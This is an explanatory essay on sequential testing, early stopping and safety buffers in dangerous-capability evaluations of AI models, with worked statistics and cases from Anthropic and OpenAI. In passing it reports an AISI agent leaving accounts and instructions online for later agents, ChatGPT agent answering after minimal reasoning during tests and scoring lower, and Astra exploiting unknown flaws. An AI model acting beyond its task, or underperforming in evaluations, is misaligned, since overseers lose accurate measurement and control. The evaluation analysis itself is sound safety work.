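A success is 2.5 times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one, and 0.916 is the logarithm of 2.5. Testing stops with the verdict "above" when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and with the verdict "below" when it reaches −2.944. Here is one possible run:

| Trial | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
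| 1 | Success | 0.916 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.446 |
| 3 | Success | 1.362 |
| 4 | Success | 2.278 |
| 5 | Failure | 1.808 |
| 6 | Success | 2.724 |
| 7 | Success | 3.640, so testing stops at "above" |

Four straight successes would end the test sooner, with a total of 3.664, while seven straight failures would end it with the opposite conclusion and a total of −3.290.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 12 trials on average if the model's true success rate is 50%, and about 14 if it is 20%. A fixed-length test would need 28 trials to keep both error rates at or below 5%.

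The test is slowest for models between the two rates. At a true rate of about 34%, successes and failures cancel out on average, so the test takes about 20 trials and its verdict is close to a coin toss. The choice of 20% and 50% therefore matters a lot, and evaluators could be tempted to change these rates after seeing the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to agree on thresholds while designing a test, because disputes during the final assessment do much more damage.

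### Linked trials and unplanned stops

Wald's calculation assumes that trials are independent. If the first four trials were versions of one problem, and a model could solve either all of them or none, a model that can solve 20% of such problems would have a 20% chance of starting with four successes. If the trials were independent, that chance would be 0.16% (0.20⁴). Trials can also become linked during a test, as happened when one of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents used.

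Evaluators can group related trials and count each group as one result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial charts, recommends this block scoring for its own sequential test. Grouping makes the error rates more trustworthy but removes much of the saving from stopping early, since four successes on one problem count as one.

Stopping as soon as the results are statistically significant causes a different error. Suppose evaluators plan an ordinary 28-trial test but check for significance at the 5% level after every trial and stop once they find it. Successes in the first two trials would be enough to stop the test. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get a false "above" verdict about 13% of the time, and that rate would keep rising if testing continued past 28 trials.

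Newer "anytime-valid" methods let evaluators stop for any reason without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen limit. In the example, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*'s rule would require a total of ln 20 = 2.996 for an "above" verdict, slightly more than Wald's 2.944. If the money runs out before the total reaches that threshold, the evaluators have no verdict, but stopping early hasn't made a false alarm more likely.

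The option to stop early needn't make a test weaker. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to turn any test with a fixed number of observations into one that evaluators can stop early and that gives the same result as the original if they run it to the end.

In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) calculate the chance that the full test would end in a positive result if the remaining trials came from a model below the threshold. In the 28-trial test, a model needs ten successes to count as above the threshold. If it has eight after ten trials, even a 20% success rate from then on would give it a 90% chance of reaching ten. Evaluators could reasonably stop there, and stopping whenever this chance reaches 90% would keep the false alarm rate below 5%.

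### What a stopped test leaves unknown

A test that stops when the result is "above the threshold" gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. After four straight successes, the true success rate could be 100% or as low as 47%, the rate at which four in a row would happen 5% of the time. A model that succeeds at 60% of steps and one that succeeds at 99% could both stop the test after four trials, but in a long project the first would complete ten independent steps in a row 0.6% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

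The recorded success rate is also a poor estimate, because the test tends to stop just after a lucky streak. Every "above" verdict within the first 16 trials has a recorded rate of at least 50%, even if the true rate is 35%.

The verdict also doesn't show which skills drive the risk. If a proxy mixes planning, troubleshooting and data analysis, all four successes might be in troubleshooting. A developer needs to know which skills matter to design narrow safeguards. The filters Anthropic introduced in 2025, for example, target long chains of help with weapons work and aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up.

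How strong a model's safeguards need to be depends on how far past the threshold it is. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and a much stronger model might need protection against states as well. A developer with two thresholds therefore has to keep testing after a model reaches the lower one, to show that it is still below the higher one. This may require the test variants that stopping early was meant to avoid.

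### Ruling out still takes full effort

Ruling out a threshold can take more testing than showing that a model has reached it, even though Wald's test needs about as many trials to reach "below" as to reach "above" for a single version of the model. A "below" verdict applies only to the version tested. If the ordinary model fails, a version with tools might pass, and if that fails too, a version without refusals might pass. Evaluators can't rule out the threshold until they have tested the strongest version an attacker could plausibly make.

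Suppose there are four versions and the model succeeds 20% of the time in each. The evaluators would make every variant and run about 56 trials (4 × 14). If they had started with the strongest version, they would have needed only about 14. If the ordinary model had been above the threshold, they would probably have stopped after about 12 trials and made no variants.

Repeating the test also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each of four steps, the chance of at least one is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). To keep the total near 5%, evaluators could allow 1.25% at each step. This raises the upper line from 2.944 to 4.331, so a model needs five straight successes instead of four.

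Early stopping avoids the most danger when a model is already clearly dangerous. This is worthwhile because a full-strength variant of such a model would be especially harmful if stolen. A variant that stays below the threshold would be less useful to a thief, but evaluators can't know that it will stay below until they have made it.

### Decisions on incomplete evidence

Developers have acted before finishing their measurements, though not by a rule like Wald's. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models, before determining whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so the company could no longer rule out that ASL-3 was needed. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

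In terms of Wald's test, Anthropic applied the protections because the evidence had not reached the lower line, without waiting for it to reach the upper one. Anthropic planned to keep evaluating the model after this decision and said it might relax the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

More testing didn't bring clear answers about Anthropic's models in general. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

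Anthropic didn't need proof to add its own safeguards, but it acknowledged that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. This seems to me the most serious drawback of stopping early, because outsiders will want evidence even when suspicion is enough for a developer to add safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had been close to that level, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to it.

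The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No higher than earlier models, but above the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Higher than earlier models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
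| Fifteen VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong | Like o3, failed to answer them correctly |

SecureBio, which ran the last two tests, picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the results are a poor measure of the two models' overall ability. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each of the ten biology questions correctly, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio also started two other tests, but during them the agent began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of searching and running code, and it scored below o3.

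Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI called its evaluations a lower bound because more training or better tools could bring out more ability. The evidence justified caution but didn't measure the size of the uplift. OpenAI soon treated GPT-5 as High for the same reasons.

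The companies' policies have since changed or are about to. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now plans to publish reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The policy's version history lists three more updates by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI made its 2025 decisions under version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, it said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and release.

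That announcement followed OpenAI's decision about Astra, a case that shows what further testing can add. OpenAI based its first precautions, announced on August 7, on only a few days of preliminary tests. By September 1, further tests had convinced it that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The extra 25 days of testing provided more evidence but also produced working attacks, which early stopping is meant to avoid. While being tested on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, Astra found and exploited two others that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had already taken its first precautions based on weaker evidence, but these attacks made its final verdict much more convincing.

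The findings were useful beyond the test itself because OpenAI was reporting the two browser flaws to the component's maintainers. A full-strength biology test would have no comparable benefit, so the case for stopping early is stronger in biology than in hacking.

### Safety buffers

A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may have no time to prepare safeguards. Many developers therefore set a warning level below the threshold, with the gap serving as a safety buffer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, developers measure buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. They then look for test results that would show a model is still that far from the threshold.

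Finding such results is difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the distance to the threshold with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, because a shorter interval could lead to rushed elicitation. Better elicitation makes each test more reliable, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If it grew faster than 36-fold a year (6²), a sixfold buffer would run out before the next test.

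The buffer also has to cover the time it takes to run the test and install safeguards. When ability doubles at a steady rate, the warning level is

warning level = threshold / 2^(T/d)

where T is the total delay and d is the doubling time, both in months. Suppose a developer's threshold is a hacking task that takes an expert 40 hours. It tests every six months, needs one month for the test and then three months for the safeguards, so T is 10. With the doubling time of 8 months that AISI estimated in November 2025, the warning level would be about 17 hours. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it would be about 9 hours. A developer that kept the old warning level could find its model past the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

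Even the lower figure holds only if the test finds the model's full ability. Redwood Research points out that a safety margin can allow for imperfect elicitation, but the developer has to estimate how much ability its tests miss. If an attacker could get the model to complete tasks twice as long, the developer would have to halve the warning level again, to less than 5 hours.

Developers can also shorten the delay. Under a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company may test more often or move its warning level if progress is too fast for the buffer. Testing more often is probably the better choice while quick tests are still informative. Once models pass most of those tests, as Anthropic's do in biology, testing more often would require frequent laboratory trials, which take too long.

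Anthropic has now gone beyond a warning level for one threshold, AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company declared the threshold met because of expected progress, not what current models had shown. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is a forecast and the earlier statement is about one model.

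Acting on a forecast gives a developer the most time to prepare, but it depends on trend lines that have recently been unreliable. A developer can also gain time by slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. Models inside the company could still cross a threshold during such a pause, so the company would still have to test them on schedule.
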